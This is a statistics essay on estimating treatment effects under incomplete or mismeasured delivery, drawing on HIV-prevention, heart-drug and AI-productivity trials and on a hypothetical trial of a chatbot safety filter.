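On 18 April 2011, Family Health International announced that it would end its FEM-PrEP trial early. It reported 95% adherence but said it was too early to conclude that PrEP had not worked (aidsmap, *Study of HIV drug for prevention in women closes*, 2011). MTN (2011), the research network behind VOICE, also said that FEM-PrEP could not settle whether Truvada was effective. The Los Angeles Times' *HIV prevention trial with Truvada halted prematurely for lack of efficacy* described researchers as "at a loss" and listed low adherence, a true lack of effect in women and an unknown cause as possible explanations.

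Others drew firmer conclusions. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation, an advocacy group, took the trial as a failure of the drug and demanded a halt to its approval for prevention, in a statement carried by Fierce Pharma (2011). AFP's *Oral pill trial to halt HIV in women is stopped* (2011) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised women against using PrEP for the time being, but the agency added that it would not know whether PrEP worked for women until this and other trials had reported conclusive results.

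An earlier trial had already given reason to distrust the 95%. HIV i-Base pointed out that participants in iPrEx, a trial among men who have sex with men, had reported similarly high adherence, but drug tests had shown that they took the drug far less often than they said.

Researchers presented the FEM-PrEP blood test results at a conference in March 2012, alongside those from Partners PrEP. aidsmap (2012) then reported that adherence explained the difference between the trials' results. NEJM Clinician noted that the VOICE result was still unexplained because nobody had drug data from that trial yet. The FDA approved Truvada for prevention in July 2012.

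The breakdown share shows why the blood tests mattered so much. FEM-PrEP's interval rules out reductions in infection of more than 41%. In Partners PrEP, Truvada reduced infections among women by 66%. If 81% of those women were taking it, and they had the same underlying risk as those who weren't, Truvada reduced infections among the women who took it by about 66/0.81, or 81%. The breakdown share is then 41/81, or about 0.5. If adherence had been 88%, FEM-PrEP would have been strong evidence that Truvada protected its participants much less than it protected the women in Partners PrEP, but with adherence at 37% it is not. The 37% comes from only 95 women, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 47%, is below the breakdown share.

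If the drug worked this well and 36% of the women in FEM-PrEP took it, it should have reduced infections by about 29%. With only 68 infections, the trial had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

The same calculation doesn't explain every result. For tenofovir alone in VOICE, it predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.74, well below the interval of 0.97 to 2.29. Part of the gap may be because women who used the products were already at lower risk of HIV, which left fewer infections to prevent. Chance probably contributed too, since the interval barely includes 1, the hazard ratio for a pill with no effect. iPrEx is also hard to explain this way, because it found a 44% reduction even though only 44% of the uninfected participants tested had tenofovir in their blood. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that missed doses may matter less with rectal exposure than with vaginal exposure.

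The blood tests also don't prove that FEM-PrEP would have succeeded with better adherence. *Efficacy of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV-1 prevention among high risk heterosexuals*, by Murnane, Celum and colleagues, discusses the hypothesis that PrEP protects less well where HIV is more common. Infection rates in the placebo groups fit this hypothesis, at 5.0 per 100 person-years in FEM-PrEP and 2.0 in Partners PrEP. Low adherence is still the usual explanation for FEM-PrEP's result. *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback* cites a combined analysis of the trials in women, which estimated 61% protection among those whose blood levels indicated more than 75% adherence.

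Treating adherence as yes or no also hides variation over time. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports that, in a random sample of 150 participants, 23% had rarely or never taken the drug, but drug levels rose and fell over time in 60%. A filter that runs only on some days raises the same problem. Researchers can use its average running time as the delivery share only if its benefit is proportional to that time.

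### A workplace experiment that relied on a survey

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of ways of working with AI, not of a safety measure, in which the only evidence of delivery was self-reports. In the trial, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs to write a plan with Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, assigned half of the pairs to a protocol that required them to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The other pairs worked however they liked.

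Many pairs could not follow the protocol. The researchers later used survey answers to classify the 194 people assigned to it. Of these, 37 had met their partner and used Copilot together, 51 had met but used it separately, and 77 had been unable to meet. The other 29 did not answer the relevant questions.

The share who followed the protocol is therefore between 19% (37/194) and 34% (66/194). Leaving out the 29 gives 22%, but that assumes they resembled the people who answered, and they probably didn't. The 93 comparison pairs that submitted a plan averaged 15.6 out of 22, while the 84 of them in the compliance analysis averaged 17.2. The second average is model-based, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that pairs with missing answers did much worse.

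The survey answers may also contain errors. Partners either met or didn't, so each of the three categories should contain an even number of people, but all three numbers are odd. The missing answers could account for this, but some partners may also have given different accounts of the same half hour. Comparing their answers would be an easy way to check. The classification also covers only the assigned group. If some comparison pairs happened to work in much the same way, π is smaller than the share who followed the protocol.

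The result on this task wasn't null. Pairs assigned to the protocol scored 4.96 points lower, with an interval from 3.20 to 6.71. But even perfect compliance data would not let us calculate the effect of following the protocol from this difference. Of the 62 pairs that submitted a plan and could be classified, 22 (35%) had followed the protocol. Dividing −4.96 by 0.35 gives an estimated effect of about −14 points. The pairs that followed the protocol averaged 12.5, so for that estimate to be right, they would have had to average more than 26 without it, on a scale that ends at 22.

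At least one assumption behind the division must therefore be wrong. Pairs that failed to connect may have lost writing time, which would violate the exclusion restriction. All the protocol pairs also worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. In addition, 26 of the 97 protocol pairs submitted no plan, compared with 4 of the 97 others.

### How recording errors change the delivery contrast

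Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes/no record. Sensitivity is the share of delivered cases that the record shows as delivered, and specificity is the share of undelivered cases that it shows as undelivered. If p is the true delivery share in a group, then

recorded share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The second term counts false positives. Rearranging gives

recorded share = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

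If the error rates are the same in both groups, the term (1 − specificity) is also the same and disappears when we subtract one group's recorded share from the other's. What remains is

recorded contrast = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the filter ran on 50% of the assigned accounts and 10% of the comparison accounts, so π is 0.4. An analyst who can't see the company's servers judges which accounts the filter ran on from the style of the replies, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The analyst records the filter as running on 60% of the assigned accounts and 36% of the comparison accounts. The recorded contrast is 0.24, which equals 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.7 − 1).

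The effect of assignment was −0.4 percentage points. Dividing this by the true contrast of 0.4 gives a complier effect of −1.0 point, but dividing it by the recorded contrast of 0.24 gives −1.67 points, an overstatement of two thirds. The error also makes the null result look less informative than it is. The recorded contrast is right at the breakdown share for a halving of harm, so an analyst who uses it can't confidently rule out a halving, but one who used the true contrast could.

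An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the error by dividing 0.24 by 0.6. These rates can come from an audit of a random subsample or from tests on cases where delivery is certain. *Establishing adherence–concentration–efficacy thresholds of TDF–FTC pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* reports a test of the second kind for Truvada. Researchers randomly assigned 45 African women to two, four or seven doses a week and watched them take the pills, to learn what drug levels each schedule produces. For the filter, the analyst could test replies known to have passed through it.

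### When nobody knows the error rates

The complier effect can be bounded even without knowing the error rates. Ura (2017), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment*, keeps monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, and assumes that assignment affects the record only through actual delivery. The errors can otherwise be of any kind or size, and can be related to the outcome. Under these assumptions, the complier effect has the same sign as the effect of assignment. In magnitude, it is at least as large as the effect of assignment and no larger than the ratio estimate, which is the effect of assignment divided by the recorded contrast.

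The upper limit holds because only compliers' delivery changes with assignment. The records of always-takers and never-takers may be wrong, but they are wrong equally often in both assignment groups, so the errors cancel out. The recorded contrast therefore cannot exceed the true share of compliers, and dividing by it can overstate the effect but not understate it. In the example, the complier effect must lie between −0.4 and −1.67 points, a range that includes the true value of −1.0. Ura also shows that the data sometimes justify a tighter upper limit, and that a second record can help even if it is also flawed.

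These limits apply to the true effect of assignment, which a trial only estimates. In the filter trial, the 95% interval for that effect extends to a reduction of 1.2 points. With a recorded contrast of 0.24, a reduction of about 5 points among compliers (1.2 / 0.24) is therefore still possible.

Errors that depend on assignment are worse because they can make the recorded contrast too high, as happened in FEM-PrEP. The researchers could set the placebo group's delivery share at zero without pill counts, because nobody in that group was supposed to have the drug. In the drug group, use was 88% by pill count but about 36% by blood test. The false positives raised the recorded share in the drug group alone, so they did not cancel out. Dividing by 0.88 would have given an upper limit of 47% on the reduction among women who took the drug, whereas dividing by 0.36 gives no limit.

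A company's logs can fail in the same way. If the software marks the filter as "on" for every account on the assignment list, the log only copies that list, and the recorded contrast is 1.0 even if the filter crashed on most of those accounts. If the true contrast were 0.2, the company would report that the filter prevents at most 1.2 points of harmful exposure where it runs, when the correct limit is 6.1. Ura shows that if errors can depend on assignment in any way, the record provides no information about the complier effect, although weaker limits on the effect can still be set without the record. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing stored replies from both groups in the same way, without telling the tester which group a reply came from.

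Ura's limits still hold when errors depend on the outcome, but such errors can make the correction for sensitivity and specificity wrong, because the error rates among compliers may differ from the average. They also distort any comparison based on the record itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 assigned users see a warning that does nothing, and 10% of users come to harm whether or not they see it. Half of the harmed users who saw the warning say they didn't, and everyone else reports accurately. Of the 475 people who report seeing it, 25 came to harm, or 5.3%. Of the 525 who report not seeing it, 75 came to harm, or 14.3%, so the warning appears to have cut harm by more than 60%.

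## Why comparing those who complied misleads

In the warning example, the comparison was misleading because some users misreported what they had seen. It can also mislead when the records are perfect, because users who see a warning may differ in other ways from users who don't. The risk is greatest after a null result, when a company with good logs will want to look only at the accounts where its safety measure ran.

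### Three ways to regroup a trial by delivery

A per-protocol analysis drops the units that didn't get their assigned condition and compares the rest of the two groups. An as-treated analysis keeps every unit but regroups them by what they got. A dose-response analysis usually stays within the group assigned the measure and compares units that got more of it with units that got less. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) cites a review in which 98 of 100 trials from leading medical journals reported some departure from the assigned treatment, so researchers often have occasion to try these analyses.

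Suppose the filter has no effect. In each group of 10,000 accounts, 2,000 belong to heavy users, 30% of whom see a harmful reply during the month, and 8,000 belong to light users, 5% of whom see one, so the overall rate is 10%. The filter tends to crash in long conversations, so in the assigned group it runs on 90% of the light users' accounts but only 25% of the heavy users'.

| Analysis | Harm rate with the measure | Harm rate it is compared with | Apparent reduction |
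| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As randomised | 10.0% (all assigned accounts) | 10.0% (comparison group) | None |
| Per-protocol | 6.6% (assigned accounts where the filter ran) | 10.0% (comparison group) | 34% |
| As-treated | 6.6% | 12.1% (all accounts without the filter) | 45% |
| Dose-response | 6.6% | 21.3% (assigned accounts where it didn't run) | 69% |

A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where these false benefits come from. Arrows run from assignment to delivery, from delivery to harmful exposure, and from heavy use to both delivery and exposure. Comparing people by whether the treatment was delivered therefore mixes the effect of heavy use with that of the treatment. Only the random draw decides assignment, so no arrow points to it, and comparing the groups as randomised avoids this confounding.

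As-treated and dose-response analyses compare accounts by delivery of the filter. Heavy use affects both delivery and exposure, and exposure affects harm, so delivery and harm would be connected even if the filter were useless. Heavy use is therefore a confounder.

A per-protocol analysis still compares accounts by assignment, but it keeps only those whose delivery matched their assignment. It keeps every comparison account, since none was supposed to have the filter. In the assigned group, heavy users' accounts are less likely to match, so heavy users make up 6.5% of the accounts kept, compared with 20% in the comparison group.

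Any selection of participants after assignment can bias the comparison in the same way. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives the example of attention checks, which researchers use to exclude participants who aren't concentrating. If a warning makes some people concentrate harder, and a chatbot sways attentive people more or less easily than inattentive ones, then excluding the inattentive makes the warned and unwarned groups no longer comparable.

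A trial that Dodd and colleagues describe suggests that confounding can arise even when people miss treatment because the delivery system failed, rather than by choice. Researchers assigned 450 Indonesian villages to vitamin A for young children or to no treatment, and the distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children who should have had it. Assignment to vitamin A cut mortality by about 40%. If the unreached children had been at ordinary risk, the reduction among the others would have been about 50% (40/0.8), but the estimated complier effect was more than 70%. Both estimates can be right only if the unreached children had roughly three times the others' underlying risk of death, perhaps because poor or remote households are harder to supply.

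### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known case of this bias is a medical trial, the Coronary Drug Project. Between 1966 and 1969, it enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned each to one of five drugs or a placebo. Neither the men nor their doctors knew which they were given. One of the drugs, clofibrate, changes the level of fats in the blood. After five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men assigned clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 assigned the placebo (p = 0.55).

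At visits every four months, clinic staff estimated how many of the prescribed capsules each man had taken. In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules died, compared with 24.6% of those who had taken less. Anyone who saw only those figures could have concluded that clofibrate cuts deaths by nearly 40% in men who take it.

In 1980 the project's researchers published the same comparison for the placebo group. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reproduce the original figures:

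| Group | Deaths, at least 80% of capsules taken | Deaths, fewer taken | Gap | Gap after adjusting for 40 characteristics at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points | 9.4 points |

Men who took their placebo faithfully were about half as likely to die as men who didn't. The placebo can't have caused this, so the two groups must have differed in some other way. The 40 characteristics explained less than a third of the gap in mortality.

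The table also shows that comparing the men who took at least 80% of their capsules in each group (15.0% against 15.1%) would not have misled anyone. The capsules looked alike and adherence was similar in both groups, so much the same kinds of men probably fell below 80% in each. The filter trial does not allow an equivalent comparison. Its comparison accounts had no filter that could crash, so nobody can identify the ones on which it would have run.

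The same pattern appears in other trials. *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by Curt Furberg in the James Lind Library, describes a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. In the aspirin group, 6.1% of good adherers and 21.9% of poor adherers died, compared with 5.1% and 22.0% in the placebo group. A meta-analysis that Furberg cites, which included neither of these trials, found that among people taking placebos, good adherers had 0.56 times the odds of death of poor adherers. Among those taking drugs, the figure was 0.55. But the pattern didn't appear in the Coronary Drug Project's own high-dose oestrogen group, according to unpublished data that Furberg mentions.

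Good adherence may be a sign of a healthier life in general. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study of women on placebo in which those who took less than 80% of their pills had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.67 times the rate of cancer deaths. Another study it cites linked good adherence to fewer car and workplace accidents, which suggests that caution or conscientiousness plays a part. Illness can also cause poor adherence. For example, a man with a failing heart may stop taking his capsules because he is dying.

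### What later reanalyses recovered

For decades, many trial researchers took the 1980 result as proof that no adjustment could make a comparison by adherence trustworthy. Murray and Hernán tested this by reanalysing the placebo group with newer methods. Since a placebo shouldn't affect mortality, a successful adjustment should bring the difference in mortality between participants who adhered and those who didn't close to zero.

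Their main tool, inverse probability weighting, gives each unit that complied a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a unit like it would comply. In the example of the useless filter, each light user's account on which the filter ran counts as 1/0.9 accounts, and each heavy user's as 1/0.25, or four. The 7,200 light accounts then stand for 8,000 and the 500 heavy accounts for 2,000, which restores the original mix. The weighted harm rate is

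(8,000 × 5% + 2,000 × 30%)/10,000 = 10.0%

This equals the rate in the comparison group, so the false benefit disappears.

Over five years, the causes of compliance change. A man may develop heart failure in the third year, stop taking his capsules and die in the fourth, and nothing measured at the start will explain why he stopped. Ordinary regression can't just include later measurements, because the treatment may have affected them. In Bulbulia's example, yoga makes people more flexible, and flexible people are more likely to keep doing yoga. Adjusting for flexibility measured partway through creates a new bias, but the original bias remains if flexibility is ignored. Inverse probability weighting avoids both problems by calculating the probability of compliance at each visit from everything recorded up to then.

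Murray and Hernán also changed how the analysis handled missed visits. The 1980 researchers had treated a missed visit as no capsules taken. But men who had just missed a visit died at 1.8 times the rate of those who hadn't, so this rule counted some dying men as poor adherers. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last recorded adherence, and stopped counting him after three missed visits in a row.

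With the new rule, the unadjusted gap was 11.0 points. Adjusting for characteristics at the start reduced it to 7.0, and weighting for later changes reduced it to 2.5 (95% interval −2.1 to 7.0). But when Murray and Hernán went back to the old rule, which counted every missed visit as no capsules taken, 7.6 points remained after all the adjustments.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used models that accounted for when each man died. The adjusted gaps ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points. The intervals are very wide, so these results are weaker support than they look. The main estimate was 0.01 points, with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2, which doesn't rule out the 9.4-point gap that remained after adjustment in 1980. The 2016 interval excludes a gap that large, but not one of 7 points.

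Researchers who already know that the answer should be zero can also keep adjusting until they get zero, which they can't do when estimating the unknown effect of a drug. But most of the alternative rules for missed visits that Murray and Hernán tried in 2016 gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern.

Furberg concluded in 2009 that there was no established way to adjust for the differences between good and poor adherers. The reanalyses show that this was too pessimistic, at least for a trial with unusually rich records. But they don't justify the unadjusted comparison, and Hernán calls naive per-protocol analyses dangerous.

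### When a per-protocol analysis can be defended

*Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials* states the main requirement, conditional exchangeability. Among units with the same measured characteristics, whether a unit complied must not help predict the outcome it would have had under either assignment. Researchers therefore need to measure every important shared cause of compliance and the outcome, including causes that arise during the trial. They also need some compliers in every group of similar units. If the filter had never run for heavy users, for example, there would have been no heavy users' accounts among the compliers to give extra weight.

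Estimating the complier effect doesn't require measuring these causes, but it does require the exclusion restriction and monotonicity to hold. Murray and Hernán consider its assumptions extreme for treatments that people must keep up over time.

No dataset can prove that researchers have measured all the shared causes, so a defensible analysis also asks how strong an unmeasured one would have to be. For a yes/no trait,

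bias = difference in how common the trait is × difference in harm rate between units with and without it

Suppose that after weighting, the harm rate is 2 percentage points lower on the filtered accounts than in the comparison group. The company hasn't recorded what people talk about, and users who discuss self-harm are 20 points more likely to see a harmful reply. If they make up 15% of the comparison group but only 5% of the weighted filtered accounts, the bias is 0.10 × 20, or 2 points. That accounts for the whole difference, so the filter may have done nothing. If an imbalance that large is implausible, the result is more credible.

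A placebo group provides another check, as in the Coronary Drug Project. Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020) used this check in CHARM, a heart failure trial. After adjustment, they found no association between placebo adherence and mortality (hazard ratio 0.91), although the interval was wide, from 0.51 to 2.52. Their per-protocol hazard ratios for the drug were 0.91 to 0.93, close to the effect of assignment. The check works only for outcomes that a placebo can't affect, so it would be much less useful for pain.

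Sometimes the adjusted result differs from the original null. The ALLHAT-LLT trial assigned people to either pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or usual care, and found no effect on deaths. *Estimating the Effect of Pravastatin versus Usual Care Under Full Adherence* (Russo, Siefkas and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for factors related to adherence and estimated that pravastatin lowers five-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.9) in people who keep taking it.

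That may be right, but poor adherence in the pravastatin group doesn't fully explain the null result. A third of that group had stopped taking the drug by the fifth year, which would shrink a 3-point benefit to about 2 points, and a trial of more than 10,000 people would probably have detected that. Statin use in the usual-care group may have diluted the effect further. Remaining differences between people who adhered and those who didn't could also explain part of the 3 points, and without a placebo group, nobody can check for them in the same way.

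All these methods need an accurate record of delivery for each unit, which a log that merely copies the assignment list can't provide.

### METR's developer trials

People can also drop out before a trial has any record of them. METR had this problem when it repeated its trial of AI coding tools, though both trials measured productivity rather than testing a safety measure. In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

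*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the first trial, in which AI tools from February to June 2025 slowed developers by an estimated 19% (interval 2% to 39%). The second trial began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI changed task time by −18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

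By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

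Developers then left some of the submitted tasks unfinished, more often when METR had prohibited AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

Withholding a task has different consequences from abandoning it, because developers withhold tasks before randomisation and abandon them after. Suppose eight out of every ten tasks take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 3 hours with AI and 20 without. If developers submit and finish every task, AI reduces the average time per task from 5.6 hours to 2.2, or by 61%.

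If developers withhold the two long tasks, both conditions average 2 hours. The estimated effect of AI is therefore zero, which is correct for the tasks in the trial and wrong only if someone applies it to all the developers' work. Similarly, if some developers refuse to join, the comparison remains fair for those who took part but may not hold for those who refused.

If developers instead submit the long tasks but give up on them when they can't use AI, the average completed task takes 2.2 hours with AI and 2.0 without. AI then appears to make work 10% slower, although it greatly speeds up two of the tasks and slows none. The apparent slowdown arises because the two conditions no longer contain the same kinds of work.

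METR expects its estimates to understate the benefit of AI, since the missing developers and tasks are probably those with the most to gain. It considers unfinished tasks a less severe problem than refusal and withholding. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. If they counted the waiting time, this too would make AI look slower than it was.

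METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's overall effect, but predictions about particular tasks seem to be somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation and gave no uncertainty intervals, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

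TFD also calculated what the result might be if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most in the data. The result was a speed-up of about 20%, but as TFD says, this is only an illustration, because nobody has data on the missing work. For the same reason, weighting can't solve METR's problem, since it can give more weight to tasks like the missing ones only if the trial contains some.

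A safety trial could lose its most informative units in the same way. If the operators of the riskiest chatbots won't join a trial of a filter because they might have to go without it, the trial will mainly include chatbots with little harm to prevent. A null result would then be unsurprising, even if the filter ran on every account assigned to it.

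## What can be inferred when delivery was not observed

A trial without a record of delivery for each unit directly estimates only the effect of assignment. How much that effect reveals about the measure depends on whether it is clearly different from zero and on what other evidence there is about delivery.

### What the effect of assignment implies by itself

If the exclusion restriction and monotonicity hold, the effect of assignment is the complier effect multiplied by π, the proportion of compliers. Since π lies between 0 and 1, a non-zero effect of assignment has the same sign as the complier effect and can't be larger in magnitude.

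Suppose 8.5% of the assigned accounts in the filter trial had seen a harmful reply, against 10.0% of the comparison accounts. The effect of assignment would be −1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to −0.7. Even without delivery records, the company could conclude that the filter reduces harm by at least 0.7 points on the accounts where assignment switched it on. It could also conclude that delivery hadn't failed completely, because a filter that never ran couldn't have produced the difference. But a 1.5-point difference only requires π to be at least 0.015, because no effect on a rate can exceed 100 points.

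The actual estimate was −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +0.4, and it supports neither conclusion. If π has no lower limit, this interval is compatible with a complier effect of any size. For example, it is compatible with a 50-point reduction if π is 0.024 or less.

The conclusion about the sign also depends on monotonicity. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 paper, Balke and Pearl (2013) invent a case in which the sign is wrong. A company posts free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of a city's households. Ulcers develop in 81% of the people who get a sample and 36% of those who don't, so to someone who sees only these rates, the antacid seems to cause ulcers. But only 31% of the people with a sample take the antacid, compared with 64% of the others. From the full data, Balke and Pearl calculate that the antacid lowers the average risk of ulcers by 15 to 23 percentage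 points.

### Turning a minimum for delivery into a range of effects

A null result becomes informative once someone can defend a minimum for π. Dividing both ends of the interval by that minimum gives the complier effects that the trial leaves open. For the filter trial, these are:

| Minimum for π | Complier effects not ruled out (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| 0.4 | −3.1 to +1.1 |
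| 0.2 | −6.1 to +2.1 |
| 0.05 | −24.5 to +8.5 |
| None | −100 to +100 |

A maximum for π wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the smallest possible π allows the largest effects in both directions. A maximum narrows the range only when the interval excludes zero. In the example with an interval from −2.3 to −0.7, a π between 0.4 and 0.8 would put the complier effect between −5.8 and −0.9.

*Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (Picchetti, 2025) derives ranges like these for studies in which assignment may not have been random, so researchers know both π and the effect of assignment only within limits. Its formula for the lower end divides by the largest possible π, which is correct only if the effect of assignment can't be negative. For the filter trial, with π between 0.4 and 1, the formula would give −1.2 instead of −3.1 and make the null result look stronger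 than it is.

If the trial has no delivery records, a researcher can take π from another sample, such as a pilot, a set of test accounts or a later month with proper logs. Suppose the company assigns the filter to 200 test accounts and the researcher confirms that it runs on 90 of them, or 45%. Both this figure and the estimated effect of assignment have sampling error. If the researcher uses a 97.5% interval for each, the chance that at least one misses the true value is at most 5%. The effect of assignment then lies between −1.3 and +0.5 points, and the lowest plausible π is 0.37, provided no comparison account had the filter. The resulting range for the complier effect is −3.6 to +1.5 points.

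A bigger danger is that delivery differed between the two samples. If an analyst had interpreted FEM-PrEP using the 81% adherence from the Partners PrEP trial, they would have concluded that the drug prevents at most about half of infections among women who take it. In fact, adherence in FEM-PrEP was too low to set any upper limit on the drug's effectiveness. Test accounts can mislead in the same way if the filter runs more reliably on them than on ordinary accounts.

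### Bounds on the average effect for everyone

The complier effect covers only the accounts on which assignment switched the filter on, but a company that expects to fix its delivery problems needs to know the filter's effect across all accounts. Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, add that a later experiment could check a claim about all accounts, but no experiment can check which accounts are compliers.

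The epidemiologist James Robins (1989) and the economist Charles Manski (1990) showed how to put bounds on this average effect by filling in every unknown outcome first with the best case and then with the worst. Suppose the filter ran on 20% of the assigned accounts and no comparison accounts, and 10% of the assigned accounts it didn't reach saw harm. If the rate for the whole assigned group was 9.6%, the rate among the 2,000 accounts the filter reached must have been 8%.

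The simplest form of the calculation ignores the random assignment. In the best case, the filter would have prevented harm on all 1,800 accounts that saw harm without it, and did prevent harm on all 1,840 accounts that it reached and that saw none. It would then reduce harm by 3,640/20,000, or 18.2 points. In the worst case, the filter would have caused harm on all 16,200 accounts that had neither the filter nor harm, and did cause the harm on the 160 accounts that had both. It would then increase harm by 81.8 points. Bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and, as Athey and Imbens point out, always include zero.

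Random assignment narrows the bounds because the comparison group shows that the rate without the filter is 10% for accounts in general. The only unknown is the rate, θ, that the unreached 80% would have if the filter ran on them. The complier effect is −2 points, so

average effect = 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (θ − 10)

If θ is 0%, the average effect is −8.4 points, and if it is 100%, the average effect is +71.6.

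The range is 80 points wide because the filter can't reach 80% of accounts. Sampling error would add less than a point at either end, so a larger trial would hardly help. The upper end is so high because it assumes that the filter would expose every unreached account to harm, including the 90% that saw none without it. The trial can't rule this out, however implausible it is, because no unreached account had the filter. The filter might also have no effect on unreached accounts, in which case the average effect equals the effect of assignment. If assignment has zero effect, these bounds therefore provide no evidence that the measure works.

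Calculating the range of −8.4 to +71.6 requires knowing how often harm occurred on accounts the filter did not reach. *Adding covariates to bounds* (Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Ramsahai on trials that link delivery to assignment, and outcomes to assignment, but not delivery to outcomes. This happens if a company publishes how many accounts the filter reached and how many saw harm, but not the overlap. The bounds for the filter trial would then be −10.0 to +79.6. With no information about delivery in the assigned group, they would be −10.0 to +89.6.

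All these ranges except the simplest assume that no comparison account got the filter, which rules out always-takers and defiers. Balke and Pearl's method allows for both. It combines the four delivery types with four response types: units that come to harm with or without the measure, in neither case, only with it, or only without it. Each of the 16 combinations makes up an unknown share of the population. The trial shows how common each pairing of delivery and outcome was in each group, and each of those figures is the sum of some of the 16 shares. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the smallest and largest average effects among all the sets of shares that fit the data.

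Balke and Pearl show that no method can give tighter bounds than theirs without further assumptions. In the antacid example, the older approach separately bounds the ulcer rates with and without the antacid and then subtracts them, which gives a range from −36 to +1 points. Balke and Pearl's range, −23 to −15 points, excludes zero because they consider both rates together.

### The cholestyramine trial

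Bounds can also be informative in a real trial with poor compliance. Balke and Pearl applied theirs to a medical trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) describes the data as covering 165 men assigned the drug and 172 assigned a placebo. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) gives the results, where success means that a man's cholesterol fell by at least 28 points:

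| | Took the drug | Didn't take the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned the drug, success | 47.3% | 7.3% |
| Assigned the drug, no success | 13.9% | 31.5% |
| Assigned the placebo, success | 0% | 8.1% |
| Assigned the placebo, no success | 0% | 91.9% |

The success rate was 54.6% in the drug group and 8.1% in the placebo group, so the effect of assignment was 46.5 percentage points. The average effect of the drug on everyone depends on how the 38.8% of the drug group who didn't take it would have responded to it. At worst, the 7.3% who succeeded without it would have failed with it, and the effect would be 39.2 points. At best, the 31.5% who failed without it would have succeeded with it, and the effect would be 78.0 points.

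These bounds exclude zero because assignment had a large effect and few men succeeded without the drug. They would exclude zero even if nobody had recorded who took it. Under the exclusion restriction, non-takers who succeeded can't have made up more than 8.1% of the drug group, because the placebo group had the same kinds of men and only 8.1% of that group succeeded. At least 46.5% of the drug group must therefore have taken the drug and succeeded. Even if every non-taker would have failed on the drug, the average effect is still at least 46.5 − 8.1, or 38.4 points. The filter trial gives no comparable bound because its effect of assignment is so close to zero.

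Pearl called an increase of at least 39.2 points "guaranteed" if everyone took the drug. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* objects that this ignores sampling error. Roughly allowing for sampling error in groups this small lowers the minimum to about 31 points.

The exclusion restriction is also doubtful here. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the trial recorded how much of the prescribed dose each man took, so dividing them into takers and non-takers is a simplification. Of the men classed as non-takers, 18.8% succeeded (7.3/38.8), compared with 8.1% of the placebo group. If the drug did nothing for the non-takers, only 1.3% of the other men would have succeeded on the placebo. It seems more likely that some non-takers took part of the dose and benefited from it.

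### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Locher and colleagues report that, in a sample of more than 300 studies that could have used such bounds, none did. They suggest wide ranges may be one reason. They propose asking how extreme the unknown outcomes would have to be to change the conclusion.

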